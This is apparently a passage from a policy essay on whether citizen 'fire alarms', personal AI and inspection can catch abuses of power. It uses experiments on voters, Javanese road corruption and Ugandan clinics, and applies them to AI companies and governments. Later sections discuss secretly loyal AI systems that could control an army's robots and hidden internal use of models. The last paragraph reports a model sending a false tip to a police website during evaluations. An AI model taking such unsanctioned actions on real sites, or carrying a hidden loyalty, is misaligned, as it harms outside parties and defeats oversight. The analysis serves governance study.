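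Ignorance doesn't explain this. In a survey one to three weeks earlier, the vast majority of respondents had correctly identified these practices as undemocratic, and during the experiment the offending position was right in front of them. Graham and Svolik explain the result with a model in which a voter dislikes undemocratic behaviour but also dislikes policies far from her own. Suppose there is one policy issue. Let d be how much voters care about democracy, a how much they care about the issue, and g the distance between the two candidates' policies. The voters who will always choose the more democratic candidate are those whose views fall within a band in the middle, and the width of that band is

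d / (a × g).

If the candidates move twice as far apart, the band becomes half as wide. Similarly, in the experiment, 15.9% of respondents deserted the undemocratic candidate when the candidates' policies were equally attractive, and far fewer did when the policies were as far apart as possible.

Voters in real campaigns could punish violations more or less than respondents did in this experiment. They might punish less because they have something at stake and, if they are busy, may never hear of a violation, whereas respondents had nothing at stake and saw each one listed. But the violations in the experiment were fairly mild, and many could be legal, so more serious ones might draw more punishment. Graham and Svolik point out that Carey and colleagues had run a similar experiment and also found that partisanship could outweigh the punishment.

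Graham and Svolik also studied a real election, Montana's 2017 special election for the US House of Representatives. The night before the vote, the Republican candidate, Greg Gianforte, assaulted a reporter from The Guardian. Absentee voters had already sent in their ballots, so Graham and Svolik could compare how absentee and election-day votes had shifted since 2016. Election-day voters punished Gianforte in politically moderate precincts, but not in heavily partisan ones. He won 50.2% to 44.1%.

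### What changes when the news comes from a personal AI

A personal AI that quietly tells its user about an official's misconduct does much the same thing as the flyers and text messages in Metaketa I. It might work better. Some voters in those trials didn't understand what they had received, and an AI could answer their questions. It could also describe the other candidates, which seems to have helped in Uganda. The chatbot trials by Luettgau and colleagues suggest that people would end up with more accurate beliefs. But in the Metaketa trials, people learned something and still thought no differently of the politician, and a clearer explanation may not change their opinion.

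The Facebook ads also appeared on private screens, so private delivery can work. It helped that the ads reached much of a community with the same story in the same week, which gave people something to talk about. Personal AIs could do this by all telling most of their users about the same well-documented abuse at about the same time. AIs that only answer questions would not, because few users would ask about the same official in the same week.

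Graham and Svolik's respondents could see the violation without having to look for it, and most still stayed with their party. Even a perfect AI adviser would only put voters in the same position. Supporters of the president with the loyal AI civil service would know exactly what he had done and would still have to decide whether stopping him was worth helping the other side. Respondents were also relatively tolerant of a similar position. A candidate lost 10.5 points for saying that the governor should rule by executive order if the other party's legislators didn't cooperate, compared with 16.1 for wanting to prosecute journalists.

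Results about mayors and state legislators carry over only partly to national leaders. A national scandal automatically gets the kind of coverage that local radio gave the Brazilian audits. But people already have firm opinions about a president, so a new revelation may not surprise them much, and his supporters have more to lose if he loses power. An attempted coup would be a far bigger shock than an inflated road contract, and none of these experiments tested anything on that scale.

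These studies apply less directly to AI companies because voters don't elect their executives. A voter who wants to punish a company has to find a politician who will act against it, which is hard when neither party stands out on AI. Courts and prosecutors can act without waiting for an election. Brazil's auditors sent their reports to public prosecutors as well as the media, so a corrupt mayor risked prosecution even if no voters heard about the audit.

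## Who does the watching when everyone benefits from it?

Prosecutors and judges usually need someone to bring them a case. Somebody has to read the contract, check the accounts or sit through the meeting, and then complain. If the complaint succeeds, everyone benefits, including people who did none of this work, so it is tempting to leave the work to others. Economists call this free-riding.

### Why large groups leave the work undone

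The economist Mancur Olson built a theory of politics on this temptation in his 1965 book *The Logic of Collective Action*. He argued that a member of a large group bears the full burden of her own effort but gets only a small share of what it achieves, and she gets the same share of other people's efforts if she does nothing. He therefore rejected the common assumption that a group with a shared interest would organise to defend it, much as one person would. If a good is worth V to the whole group and costs C to provide, a member whose share is s will provide it alone only if s × V is larger than C. In a group of a thousand equal members, the good has to be worth more than a thousand times what it costs.

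Olson expected small groups to do better, partly because each member's share of the benefit is larger and partly because members notice who isn't helping. A group can also do well if one member has enough at stake to pay for everything, as when the largest firm in an industry pays for lobbying that helps its smaller rivals. He thought most large groups have to compel people to contribute or offer contributors something extra, such as insurance that a union provides only to members.

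Watching officials is a good of this kind. *Monitoring Corruption* (Olken 2007) studied Indonesian villages that were each building a road with a grant of about $8,800. Around 24% of the spending went missing. A typical village had 2,500 adults, so recovering all the missing money would have been worth about 85 cents to each of them. That was more than a day's spending for most villagers, and would justify an evening at a meeting if one person's attendance could recover it all. But one more attendee would rarely achieve that, and each villager would be even better off if the neighbours went instead.

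*Group size effect on cooperation in social dilemmas* (2014), which compares two standard laboratory games, concludes that people cooperate less as a group grows, other things being equal, but that a larger group can cooperate more if its size raises the benefit of cooperating or lowers the cost. Protection from a power grab also differs from a road budget because people don't have to divide it. A citizen whose country avoids a coup enjoys the whole benefit, however many fellow citizens she has, but she may still hope that somebody else will raise the alarm.

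### When one report is enough

Diekmann's *Volunteer's Dilemma* (1985) analysed that hope with a simple game. Suppose N people see the same abuse, and a single report will stop it. Stopping it is worth U to each of them, and anyone who reports loses K, which is smaller than U. They all decide at the same time, without consulting each other.

A witness would report if she were the only one, because U is larger than K. If there are others, she would prefer that one of them report instead. Suppose each person stays silent with the same probability q. If she reports, she gets U − K for certain. If she stays silent, she gets U as long as at least one of the other N − 1 people reports, which happens with probability 1 − q^(N−1).

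In equilibrium, when nobody can gain by behaving differently, these two options must be equally good. If reporting were better, everyone would report, and then each person could safely stay silent. If silence were better, nobody would report, and then anyone would gain by speaking up. So

U − K = U × (1 − q^(N−1)), which gives q = (K/U)^(1/(N−1)).

The chance that all N people stay silent is q^N, or

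(K/U)^(N/(N−1)).

| People who see the abuse | Chance that a given person reports, K/U = 0.1 | Chance that nobody reports, K/U = 0.1 | Chance that nobody reports, K/U = 0.01 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 90% | 1% | 0.01% |
| 10 | 23% | 7.7% | 0.6% |
| 1,000 | 0.2% | about 10% | about 1% |

Each person becomes much less likely to report as the crowd grows, which Diekmann connected with the "diffusion of responsibility" that the psychologists Darley and Latané had described in 1968. But the chance that nobody reports levels off at K/U. In a large crowd, cutting the burden of watching and reporting to a tenth therefore makes it about a tenth as likely that nobody reports. The gain can be larger if the burden used to outweigh the benefit to any one person. Nobody would have reported then, so a fall in K/U to 0.1 would raise the chance of an alarm from zero to about 90%.

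This is a good argument for personal AI, because it doesn't require most people to pay attention. The high stakes also help. *Cooperation as a volunteer's dilemma and the strategy of conflict* points out that someone is more likely to volunteer when failure would do more damage, and a successful power grab would damage nearly everyone.

In the laboratory, large groups do better than the formula predicts. *An Experimental Examination of the Volunteer's Dilemma* (Goeree, Holt and Smith, 2017) found that individuals volunteered less in larger groups, as expected, but that it became rarer for nobody to volunteer. According to *Fact-Finding in Social Networks* (2025), experiments have typically failed to find the predicted rise in complete silence. Goeree and colleagues could explain their result by assuming that people's choices are partly random. If each of a thousand people had an independent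 1% chance of reporting out of conscience, anger or confusion, the chance that nobody would report is less than 1 in 20,000.

That calculation assumes people act independently. If one company's assistant advised most of the witnesses and told each that somebody else was bound to report, they might all stay silent. The company could instead make the assistant report everything, but then officials might have more reports than they could read.

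The formula also assumes that everyone has seen the abuse and that K includes everything a person loses by reporting it. A personal AI could save an employee a week of reading, but it couldn't stop her employer from firing her.

### When one report is not enough

Some abuses stop only if many people act. *Shared rewarding overcomes defection traps in generalized volunteer's dilemmas* (2013) describes a volunteer's dilemma that needs at least k volunteers, who each bear a loss even if too few others join them. If k is 1, complete silence can't last, because anyone would gain by speaking up, but if k is 2 or more, it can last indefinitely, because a person who acts alone bears the loss and changes nothing. Better information doesn't necessarily help. The model in *Similarity of Information and Collective Action* (2024) can have an equilibrium in which nobody takes part, whatever they have learned.

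Suppose 100 out of 1,000 people have to act, and K/U is again 0.1. Joining makes a difference only if exactly 99 of the other 999 people join. If they all join with the same probability, the chance of this is at most about 4%, whatever that probability is. Nobody would give up a tenth of the benefit for a 4% chance of securing it, so nobody joins. If K/U falls to 0.01, enough people could act, but it is still possible that nobody will.

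Making reporting easier wouldn't by itself produce a crowd of reporters. In Diekmann's original game, K/U is the ratio of a reporter's burden to the benefit each person gets if anyone reports. With 1,000 people, cutting K/U from 0.1 to 0.01 raises the expected number of reporters only from 2.3 to 4.6. That is enough people to raise an alarm, but a general strike needs far more.

### Roads in Java

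Olken's experiment fell in between, since one villager could raise a complaint about the road but others at the meeting had to support it.

The study covered 608 villages in East and Central Java in 2003 and 2004. The government paid for each road in three instalments, and the people running the project had to account for their spending at an open village meeting before they could get the next one. Only 30 to 50 people came, mostly from the village elite. To measure theft, Olken sent engineers to dig ten holes in each road and see how much sand, rock and gravel it contained. His team also asked suppliers about prices and workers about wages, and compared the estimated cost with the village's accounts. He built four short test roads to find out how much material disappears when nobody steals any.

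Before construction, Olken told randomly chosen villages that government auditors would certainly inspect the project, compared with the usual 4% chance of an audit. Missing spending averaged 19.2% in these villages and 27.7% in the others. Estimates of the effect range from about 5 to 9 percentage points depending on the method, and the smallest could be due to chance. Olken settled on about 8 points.

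Olken also tested whether ordinary villagers could do the same job. Javanese villagers consider it rude to attend a meeting without an invitation, so village heads could fill the room with their supporters. In some villages, his team arranged for 300 or 500 extra invitations, enough for about half of all households. In others, an anonymous comment form came with the invitation.

The invitations raised attendance by about 40%, and villagers returned about 140 completed forms per meeting where there were forms. Yet missing spending fell by only 1.5 to 3 percentage points on average, which could easily be chance. Meetings became more likely to discuss possible corruption, but very few led to serious action, such as replacing an official or demanding money back.

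The average hides a large difference between two kinds of theft. The invitations cut missing wages by 14 to 22 percentage points but did nothing about missing materials, which made up most of the cost. Officials typically stole wages by persuading villagers to work for free and then billing the project for their pay. A worker who exposed this could hope to get the money himself, while one who exposed a missing truckload of gravel would get only a slightly better road, shared with 2,500 other people.

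Olken found little sign that missing wages were easier for villagers to spot. Their suspicions were related to overpricing of materials and hardly at all to missing wages. The invitations also reduced missing wages less where more of the workers came from other villages and couldn't attend the meetings. He calls this evidence only suggestive, but it fits Olson's theory well.

The comment forms reduced missing spending by roughly 5 to 9 points when schools sent them home with children, but not at all when neighbourhood heads distributed them. The answers on the heads' forms were more favourable even though more money was missing, which suggests that the heads gave them to people who liked the project. Economists call this elite capture. A company that runs both a personal AI and its users' complaint channel would have a similar opportunity.

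Olken thought the forms probably revealed few new problems. They may have helped by showing people at the meeting that others agreed with a complaint, which made supporting it feel safer. This is a small example of the common knowledge that coup plotters try to prevent.

### Did the auditors make villagers feel unnecessary?

Gonzalez, Harvey and Tzachrista (2020), in a reanalysis also called *Monitoring Corruption*, give a more hopeful account of what the villagers could do. Olken had chosen villages for audits and for invitations independently, so some villages got both. Gonzalez and colleagues combined the villages that got invitations with those that got comment forms as well, and looked separately at the ones where schools had distributed them. The average shares of missing spending were:

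| | Usual 4% chance of an audit | Certain audit |
|---|---|---|
| No extra invitations | 30.3% | 19.2% |
| Invitations through schools | 21.2% | 20.1% |

When an audit wasn't guaranteed, the villagers reduced theft almost as much as the auditors did elsewhere, and Gonzalez and colleagues estimate that the villagers were almost three times as cost-effective. Inviting them had no additional effect when an audit was guaranteed.

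In villages where no audit was coming, the invitations led people to raise more problems and made serious action more likely, but they had little effect on either where auditors were coming. Attendance and speaking also rose less in the audited villages, but those differences could be due to chance.

Gonzalez and colleagues think the most plausible explanation is that villagers saw no point in making an effort when capable auditors were going to check the road anyway. The volunteer's dilemma predicts the same result, because an auditor is in effect a volunteer who is certain to act.

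This evidence is weaker than Olken's main result because it comes from much smaller groups within his experiment. If it is right, though, Olken's average understates what citizens can do when nobody else is watching and local leaders can't interfere. The lost effort did no visible harm in Java because the auditors really came, but it could do a lot of harm if citizens stopped watching an AI company because they wrongly believed a regulator was inspecting it.

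### Clinics in Uganda

An earlier trial in Uganda, Power to the People, seemed to show that citizens could save lives by watching their local clinics. VoxDev's *Does bottom-up accountability work?* (2019) describes Björkman and Svensson's study of 50 rural health centres, which gave randomly chosen communities information about their own centre's performance. Residents discussed the information at meetings, made plans and then met the staff. Deaths among children under five fell by 33%, waiting times and staff absence fell too, and communities monitored their health workers more closely. A follow-up found that the benefits had lasted four years.

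Raffler, Posner and Parkerson then helped to test a very similar programme on a much larger scale, with 376 health centres and a final survey of more than 14,000 households. Of the centres, 92 received the full programme, 95 received nothing and the rest received parts of it (Innovations for Poverty Action, *Bottom-Up Monitoring of Healthcare Providers in Uganda*). *Can Citizen Pressure Be Induced to Improve Public Service Provision?* (Raffler, Posner and Parkerson, 2026) concentrates on the 187 centres that received everything or nothing, and on 7,288 households near them.

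Organisers gave each community a report card that compared its health centre with the district average. About 100 people came to a typical community meeting. Around 50 residents then met four staff to agree on what each side would do, and the organisers came back every six months to check progress.

Twenty months after the programme began, Raffler and colleagues found no increase in citizens' monitoring or in the pressure that health workers felt. People didn't use the clinics more, and child mortality didn't fall. The trial was large enough to rule out all but a very small increase in monitoring, though its estimate of the pressure on staff was less precise.

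Care did improve slightly. Clinics ran out of important drugs less often, and more patients said staff had examined them in private and explained the diagnosis. Since citizens weren't applying more pressure, Raffler and colleagues think health workers were reacting to the programme itself. The improvement was nearly twice as large where local government officials attended the meetings. Unlike the citizens, those officials could discipline staff, but their attendance wasn't random, so the places they visited may have differed in other ways.

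The programme might have reached too few people, as fewer than 20% of households in the treated villages had heard of the meetings at the first follow-up. But a hundred well-informed people should have been enough to put pressure on one small clinic if they had wanted to. A better explanation, which Raffler and colleagues suggest, is that citizens had no real way to punish a health worker and couldn't tell whether poor care was the fault of a lazy nurse or of a government that hadn't sent the drugs. The report card showed that their clinic was worse than average, but not who was to blame. Someone who learns that an AI system has given biased answers faces much the same problem, because a mistake in training can look like a deliberate choice by the company.

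Complaints can also fail to reach anyone with the power to act on them. *Combining bottom-up monitoring and top-down accountability*, a study of corruption in Uganda, suggests this is one reason citizen monitoring often has little effect.

The two Ugandan trials may have had different results because conditions had changed. About 117 of every 1,000 children born in Uganda were dying before age five when Power to the People began in 2004. By 2014, when the larger programme started, that number had fallen to 59. In the larger trial, child mortality did fall around the centres where it had been highest at the start.

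But worse conditions don't seem to make citizens watch more closely. Raffler and colleagues compare the two trials with similar ones in Indonesia, Tanzania, India and Sierra Leone. Child mortality also fell in Sierra Leone, where it had been very high, but apparently because more people used the clinics. Researchers measured citizen pressure in every trial except the Indian one, and it increased only in Power to the People. Similar programmes can save lives in very poor places, but only one trial, of 50 clinics, provides evidence that they do so by getting residents to monitor the clinics.

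### Forests and wells

People have been more willing to watch over forests and water supplies. Slough and colleagues (2021) coordinated trials in Brazil, China, Costa Rica, Liberia, Peru and Uganda, covering 747 communities according to the University of Maryland, Baltimore County. They introduced regular monitoring in 400 of the communities and used the others for comparison. Most of the 400 took it up within a year. On average, people used somewhat less of the shared resource and were somewhat more satisfied with how their community managed it.

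EGAP's *Adoption of Community Monitoring Improves Common Pool Resource Management Across Contexts* lists surveys of residents and physical measures such as deforestation, water quality and wells' electricity use, so the researchers didn't have to rely on people's impressions alone. Newswise's *Community involvement in natural resource management leads to less overexploitation* reports a similar conclusion from the wider body of research that includes these trials, and adds that local leaders became more accountable to citizens.

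These trials show that outsiders can start a habit of watching in communities that didn't have one. It may have helped that a cleared patch of forest is easy to see and that people nearby depend on the trees. In the forest trials, the community also helped manage the forest, so residents who found a problem could act on it themselves, which Ugandan patients could not.

Technology made some of this work easier. In Peru, a smartphone app sent monitors monthly deforestation alerts based on satellite data, which is close to what people hope personal AI will do for politics. In Brazil, monitors had a sensor that measured the water level in wells. Even so, *Understanding uptake of community groundwater monitoring in rural Brazil* reports that, despite careful preparation, few of the 80 communities that were supposed to start monitoring did much of it. Having a sensor didn't make people want to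 monitor groundwater, which is hard to see and measure.

### Who would watch an AI company?

For most citizens, a secret loyalty in a government's AI is more like missing gravel than missing wages, because nobody loses pay when an engineer builds it in, there is nothing to see, and the possible victims number in the millions. A personal AI could make it easier to investigate, which would help a great deal if one good report were enough, but it would not give an ordinary user a special reason to be the one who investigates.

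Some people would have a personal reason to keep watch. A rival company might lose a contract, or a department's staff might lose their jobs to AI systems that obey the president. Each group is small and has a lot at stake, so Olson would expect it to keep watch without much encouragement. Cheap AI could help a union with three employees read documents that it once would have needed a law firm to read.

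However, these groups may not want what the public needs. The rival company may object to losing the contract but not to terms that would give the winner control over an army's AI. The staff may stop complaining if the government offers them generous pensions. In Java, the workers who came to the meetings protected their own wages, but the theft of materials continued as before.

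## Can alarms raised by the public replace regular inspection?

A union that finds something alarming in a contract still needs an official to act on it. Officials often wait for the people affected to complain instead of looking for abuses themselves, and some political scientists think this is a sensible way to supervise a government. If they are right, a country might need few inspectors to keep AI companies and agencies in check, as long as enough people with good personal AIs were ready to raise the alarm.

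### Why legislators wait for complaints

McCubbins and Schwartz (1984) argued in *Congressional Oversight Overlooked* that critics who said the US Congress neglected to check how agencies carried out its laws were looking for only one kind of oversight.

Police-patrol oversight means inspecting regularly or at random, whether or not anyone has complained. Examples in lecture slides from MIT OpenCourseWare include reading documents, commissioning scientific studies, observing work in the field and holding hearings. The alternative is fire-alarm oversight, which means waiting for affected people or groups to complain, then investigating. Congress still has to set this up, for instance by giving people access to information and a right to challenge decisions in court.

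Legislators have good reasons to prefer alarms to regular inspection. Inspectors spend much of their time on decisions that turn out to be fine, and voters don't thank legislators for that work. A constituent with a real grievance will be grateful for help and has already done some of the research at her own expense. Complaints also help when a law is vague, because Congress may not know what it objects to until somebody describes a case.

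A Congress that rarely inspects agencies isn't necessarily neglecting its job. If agencies expect the people they harm to complain, they may behave well enough that few complaints arrive. But there would also be few complaints if nobody could see what the agencies were doing.

Legislators also influence who can complain, since Congress can make access to an agency easier for the groups it wants to help (Bawn 1994, *Bureaucratic Accountability for Regulatory Decisions*). Waiting for alarms can also become a habit. A study by Elaine Kamarck, described in LegBranch's *Does Congress Need a Congressional Oversight Office?*, found that Congress still reacts to scandals but has become less willing to carry out routine oversight.

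### When a complaint is worth believing

A legislator who wants to know what an agency is doing can inspect it, ask it, or listen to an outsider who knows. Inspection takes time, the agency may hide things, and the outsider may lie. *Designing Bureaucratic Accountability* (Lupia and McCubbins, 1994) uses a simple model to work out when the legislator can learn from the outsider. A companion article, *Learning from Oversight*, uses the same approach to examine when handing power to an agency amounts to giving it up.

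In the model, an agency proposes replacing the current policy, and the legislator must accept or reject the proposal without knowing exactly what it would do. Policies are points on a line from 0 to 1, and everyone wants the policy closest to their own favourite point. An interest group that knows the truth claims that the proposal is either better or worse for her than the current policy. With probability v, somebody then reveals the truth, and a group that lied receives a penalty t. The legislator can also spend resources investigating before she decides.

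A group that lies therefore expects to lose t × v. The most it can gain by changing the legislator's decision is the distance between the two policies, so lying can't be worthwhile if that distance is smaller than t × v. If the penalty is 0.4 and the truth comes out a quarter of the time, the expected penalty is 0.1. The legislator can then trust what the group tells her about any proposal within 0.1 of the current policy, but she can't be as sure about a bigger change.

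A penalty is therefore more likely to deter a lie when the liar has little to gain. The risk of losing a legislator's trust might keep a trade association honest about a paperwork rule, but might not deter a company that could gain control of a whole industry by lying once.

Lupia and McCubbins found three other things that help:

- **Shared interests.** If the legislator is certain that the group wants the same outcome as she does, she can take its word. If she is certain that it wants the opposite, its message tells her nothing, even when it happens to be true.
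- **Costly action.** An agency that spends a lot of effort on a proposal must expect a change large enough to repay it. A complaint that took someone a month to write is similarly good evidence that she cares, though personal AI could make such complaints nearly free.
- **Checkable claims.** A check can give the legislator the answer directly, and the prospect of one makes the group more likely to tell the truth in the first place.

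She usually doesn't need all of these conditions, which include a penalty for lying, but she can't learn anything from the alarm if none of them holds.

Groups that raise alarms will often not share the interests of the officials they alert. Bawn argues that the groups a regulation affects nearly always have more extreme preferences than Congress, which must compromise among many constituents. Congress knows roughly what the Sierra Club and the National Coal Association each want from air-quality rules, so it knows that neither group's goals fully match its own. It can still learn from them if each is ready to expose the other's lies.

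Opponents can correct each other's false claims about AI when the claims concern public documents. If a campaign group says that a contract lets a company switch off an army's AI, the company's lawyers can point to the clause that forbids it. But this only works if both sides know the facts. A rival AI company would want to prove that a competitor's model has a secret loyalty, or that a claim about one is false, but without access to the model it may not be able to do either.

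Lupia and McCubbins are more optimistic about Congress in general, because it has many ways to create the conditions it needs. It makes agencies publish draft rules and take comments, and it has its own auditor, the Government Accountability Office. It can also decide who may sue. Someone challenging a regulation in federal court generally has to show harm to her own interests, and concern for the general welfare isn't enough. In one of their examples, Black parents wanted to sue the tax authority for giving tax exemptions to racially discriminatory private schools. The courts would not hear them unless their own children had been denied equal treatment. Environmental laws have loosened this requirement, but no law does so for a general loss of control over government. Since that loss would hurt everyone, there might be no one who could show the individual harm needed to sue.

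### When officials are afraid of the alarm

The threat of an alarm can also lead an official to make a bad decision. In *Fire Alarms and Democratic Accountability*, Cameron and Gordon (2021) modelled elections in which voters can't see what a politician has done and rely on a "sentinel" to tell them. The sentinel may be a neutral party, such as an ideal newspaper; a challenger who wants the politician's job; or an interested party that wants one policy whatever the facts are.

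If voters can't check what they hear, only the neutral sentinel is useful to them, because the challenger will always say the politician has failed and the interested party will always praise its favourite policy. If voters can check the evidence, the challenger will publish everything that makes the politician look bad. If the politician can also publish everything that makes her look good, voters will learn all that either side knows. Cameron and Gordon compare this to a trial with a prosecution and a defence.

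Even an interested party's silence can be informative. For example, the civil engineers' trade association always finds the country's bridges and roads in poor condition, so voters could take a year without a complaint as good news. Similarly, if an AI company that fights every strict rule doesn't object to a particular rule, that rule may not be very strict.

But checkable evidence can create a new problem if some mistakes are easier to expose than others. Suppose an official is right with probability q, and her judgement tells her to act. If she acts and is wrong, evidence of her mistake comes out with probability π₁. If she does nothing and that is wrong, the evidence comes out with probability π₀. A challenger will publish any mistake and hide any success. Acting therefore exposes her with probability (1 − q) × π₁, while doing nothing exposes her with probability q × π₀. She is safer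 doing nothing, against her own judgement, if

π₁ / π₀ > q / (1 − q).

Suppose an official must decide whether to halt an AI model that she thinks is dangerous, and there is a 70% chance that she is right. If she halts a harmless model, the company will publish proof of her mistake if it can, so let the chance of exposure, π₁, be 60%. If she leaves a dangerous model running, proof may not appear before the next election, so let the chance of exposure, π₀, be 20%. Her chance of public embarrassment is then 18% (30% × 60%) if she halts the model and 14% (70% × 20%) if she doesn't, so an official who mainly wants to keep her job will leave it running.

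Cameron and Gordon found that letting the politician advertise her successes removes this problem when the sentinel is a challenger. It doesn't always work when the sentinel is an interested party, because the politician and the sentinel can both benefit from hiding evidence against the policy the sentinel likes. An AI company and a minister who has approved its model could be in that position. *Delegation and the Regulation of Risk* reaches the related conclusion that regulators make biased and inconsistent decisions if their political masters judge them by alarms that are too crude for the subject.

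People also tend to complain only about mistakes that hurt them. Cameron and Gordon discuss Prendergast's work on agencies that provide services. A student protests when a teaching assistant marks her too low but not when he marks her too high, and an agency's clients behave similarly. A company that has received an improper favour from the government won't report it.

Even a believable alarm may not lead the responder to act. Hall and Miler (2008) noted that researchers knew far less about when individual legislators choose to step in than about the procedures that let them. How much Congress achieves when it does act is also debatable. Feinstein, in *Congress in the Administrative State*, argues that its oversight significantly affects how agencies behave, even though Congress is poorly designed for the job. Ban and Hill, in *Efficacy of Congressional Oversight*, found that hearings reduced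 the money agencies wrongly paid to contractors and clients, but only slightly relative to the size of the problem.

Having more than one responder can help, unless each leaves the work to the other. *Multiple Principals and Oversight of Bureaucratic Policy-Making* (Gailmard, 2009) models two overseers who want the same thing from an agency and share whatever they find. In this model, better tools can make the overseers worse off. Suppose finding the truth is worth 100 to each overseer, and an investigation costs 20. If each investigation succeeds 70% of the time, a second one raises the chance of finding the truth by 21 percentage points, to 91%. That increase is worth 21 to each overseer, which is more than the cost, so both investigate. If a new tool raises the success rate to 75%, a second investigation adds less than 19 points, so one overseer stops and the chance of finding the truth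 falls to 75%. Giving every regulator a better AI investigator could have the same effect.

### Should the news work like a burglar alarm?

Most citizens will never complain to a legislator, but they can act on an alarm if they hear about it in the news. In *The Good Citizen* (1998), the historian Michael Schudson argued that it is unrealistic to expect people to study every public question. He preferred the "monitorial citizen", who keeps an eye on public affairs without studying them closely. He compared such citizens to parents at a swimming pool, who look idle while their children play but are ready to jump up if something goes wrong.

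In *A New Standard of News Quality* (2003), the political scientist John Zaller borrowed from McCubbins and Schwartz to argue that news for such a citizen should work like a burglar alarm. It should make a lot of noise about a few problems that need attention, and it may be dramatic and entertaining if that gets people to listen. It doesn't have to give everyone a full daily account of public affairs.

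Lance Bennett replied in *The Burglar Alarm That Just Keeps Ringing* (2003) that the news already works much like this, and works badly. It raises alarms over things that don't deserve them and misses things that do, so citizens who wait for an alarm can't tell when to act. His earlier research suggests why some alarms are never raised. Reporters tend to take their cues from officials and cover a dispute most fully when officials disagree about it. An arrangement that suits the leaders of both parties might get little attention even if the documents are public.

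Zaller is right that people, who have limited time and motivation for politics, can respond to alarms more easily than they can follow a daily briefing. Personal AI could improve on the news by alerting each user to the few stories that matter to her. Schudson compares citizens to parents watching children at a pool, but parents can see the whole pool, while citizens watching an AI company see only what the company, its critics or the law make visible.

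### Which abuses would anyone report?

Fire-alarm oversight needs a victim who notices the harm, a way to report it, and someone willing to act on the report. Some abuses of AI meet these requirements much better than others.

| Abuse | Who might notice in time | What they would see | Who could act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Biased decisions about individuals | Rejected applicants | Their own rejection, but not the pattern | Courts and regulators |
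| Secret deal between a company and a government | Losing bidders, some officials | A lost contract, but perhaps not the terms | Legislatures and courts |
| Undisclosed internal use of a stronger model | Employees | The model at work | Possibly nobody, if no law forbids it |
| Diversion of computing power | Colleagues or customers who wanted it | Less capacity than they expected | The company's board, or a government that owns the machines |
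| Secret loyalty | Perhaps nobody | A system that seems to work normally | Courts or the army, if they still can |

Public alarms are best suited to biased decisions. Someone who doesn't get a loan knows it, has a reason to complain and can often appeal, but she can't see whether the system treats people like her unfairly. Suppose a bank's AI approves 50% of one group and 40% of an equally qualified second group. A standard statistical test would need about 400 applications from each group to have an 80% chance of detecting that gap. Personal AIs could help detect such gaps by collecting results from users who agreed to share them.

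Both parties to a secret deal benefit, and the people it harms may not know it exists. A losing bidder can complain that the process was unfair, but it probably can't reveal a private promise to give the president's office early access to a new model.

A company could reserve its strongest model for internal use in research, lobbying or hacking, and there might be no victim for some time. Customers would still get the product they paid for. By the time a rival or a government felt the effects, the company might be too far ahead for a complaint to matter.

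Outsiders can learn more about the company's equipment than about how it is used. Satellite images show data centres under construction, and power supply records give a rough idea of their computing capacity, but neither shows whether the chips are serving customers, training the next model or running thousands of AI agents for one executive. Researchers at AI companies compete for computing power, so colleagues who wanted the same chips might notice that some had gone missing. Those colleagues are more like the Javanese workers with missing wages than the villagers with missing gravel.

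Anyone can test a released model by asking it questions, and companies publish reports on their own tests. But outsiders can't test a model they don't know about, and the company chooses much of what its reports include. Laws can require companies to disclose more. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, signed in September 2025, requires the largest developers to send a state office summaries of how they assess catastrophic risks from their internal use of models. The act exempts these summaries from public-records requests, and because the companies write them, the state gets an early warning only if a company notices a danger and admits to it.

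Secret loyalties are the hardest case for public alarms. A model that is secretly loyal to one person or group can serve its users well until that person or group needs it, so users have nothing to complain about. When it does act, its first victims may be the officials who were supposed to respond to an alarm. If it controls an army's robots by then, someone may well raise the alarm, but doing so may make no difference.

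Inspectors can find abuses that nobody complains about, while waiting for an alarm would have close to zero chance of exposing them. If inspectors examine a random 5% of a company's internal AI systems each month and recognise half of the abuses they encounter, an abuse in one system has a 2.5% chance of discovery each month, or about 26% over a year. Examining 20% of the systems raises the chance over a year to about 72%. These figures assume that inspectors know which systems exist, and a recognition rate of half may be too optimistic for a well-hidden loyalty.

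Evidence on ordinary corruption also suggests that public alarms can't fully replace inspection. In Olken's study of Javanese villages, the certainty of an audit reduced theft more than extra invitations to meetings did. Brazil's lottery audits show how inspections and alarms can work together, because radio stations and rival candidates alerted the public to what the auditors had found.

### Three cases from AI companies

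OpenAI's restructuring is the most encouraging case so far for public alarms. OpenAI began as a nonprofit in 2015 and later set up a for-profit subsidiary that the nonprofit controlled. In December 2024 it published a plan to turn the subsidiary into a public benefit corporation, a company that must weigh a stated public purpose alongside profit. The nonprofit would have kept shares but given up control.

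The victim was the general public, which the nonprofit was supposed to serve, and few people would have noticed a loss. But OpenAI could hardly have made the change in secret, and the attorneys general of Delaware, where it is incorporated, and California, where it has its headquarters, already had authority to act. They supervise charities and can go to court to protect charitable assets. A coalition of California nonprofits and other groups pressed the state's attorney general to step in. In April 2025, former OpenAI employees, legal scholars and Nobel laureates sent both attorneys general an open letter, *Not For Private Gain*, asking them to stop the plan.

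In May 2025, OpenAI announced that the nonprofit would stay in control. It said it had decided this after hearing from civic leaders and talking with both attorneys general. It is unclear from that account how much the campaign mattered. The campaigners could not have blocked the plan on their own, but the attorneys general could have sued. Neither attorney general's office left the matter to the other, though Gailmard's overseers might have.

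The campaigners didn't get everything they wanted. When OpenAI completed the restructuring in October 2025, the nonprofit kept the power to appoint the company's directors but held only about 26% of the shares, and the old limits on investors' profits were gone. In return for not opposing the deal, the attorneys general obtained commitments, including one that directors would consider only the company's mission on safety and security questions. Public alarm helped win that commitment, but outsiders can't easily see how directors make these decisions, so checking that OpenAI keeps its word will take inspection or an insider willing to talk.

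The second case began on October 16, 2026, when Politico published a confidential AI bill that Anthropic had been circulating in Congress. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (2026), safety advocates objected that the bill was weaker than the main one already before Congress. Anthropic's bill required no licence for people who evaluate AI models, and it let the government block a model only by convincing a court that the model posed an imminent catastrophic risk. It would also have overridden some state laws. Anthropic conceded that the wording on state laws was "not precise enough" and promised to rewrite it.

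This alarm worked quickly because anyone could check the critics' claims against the text. The critics also had the right expertise and didn't have to persuade a court, since the company could change its draft. But the promise covered only part of what they had objected to, and no responder could force Anthropic to keep it. The bill would have become public before Congress could pass it, but the leak let critics object earlier, while the wording was still easy to change. A private contract or a decision about internal use might never become public.

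In the third case, the alarm failed even though there was a direct victim and a working channel. In July 2026, Anthropic's model Claude Haiku 4.5 sent a false tip to a Philadelphia police website about unsolved murders. Anthropic's October report, *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026), describes the tip as one of several unintended actions on real websites. Anthropic considered the effects minimal, but it suspended live internet access for all its internal evaluations.

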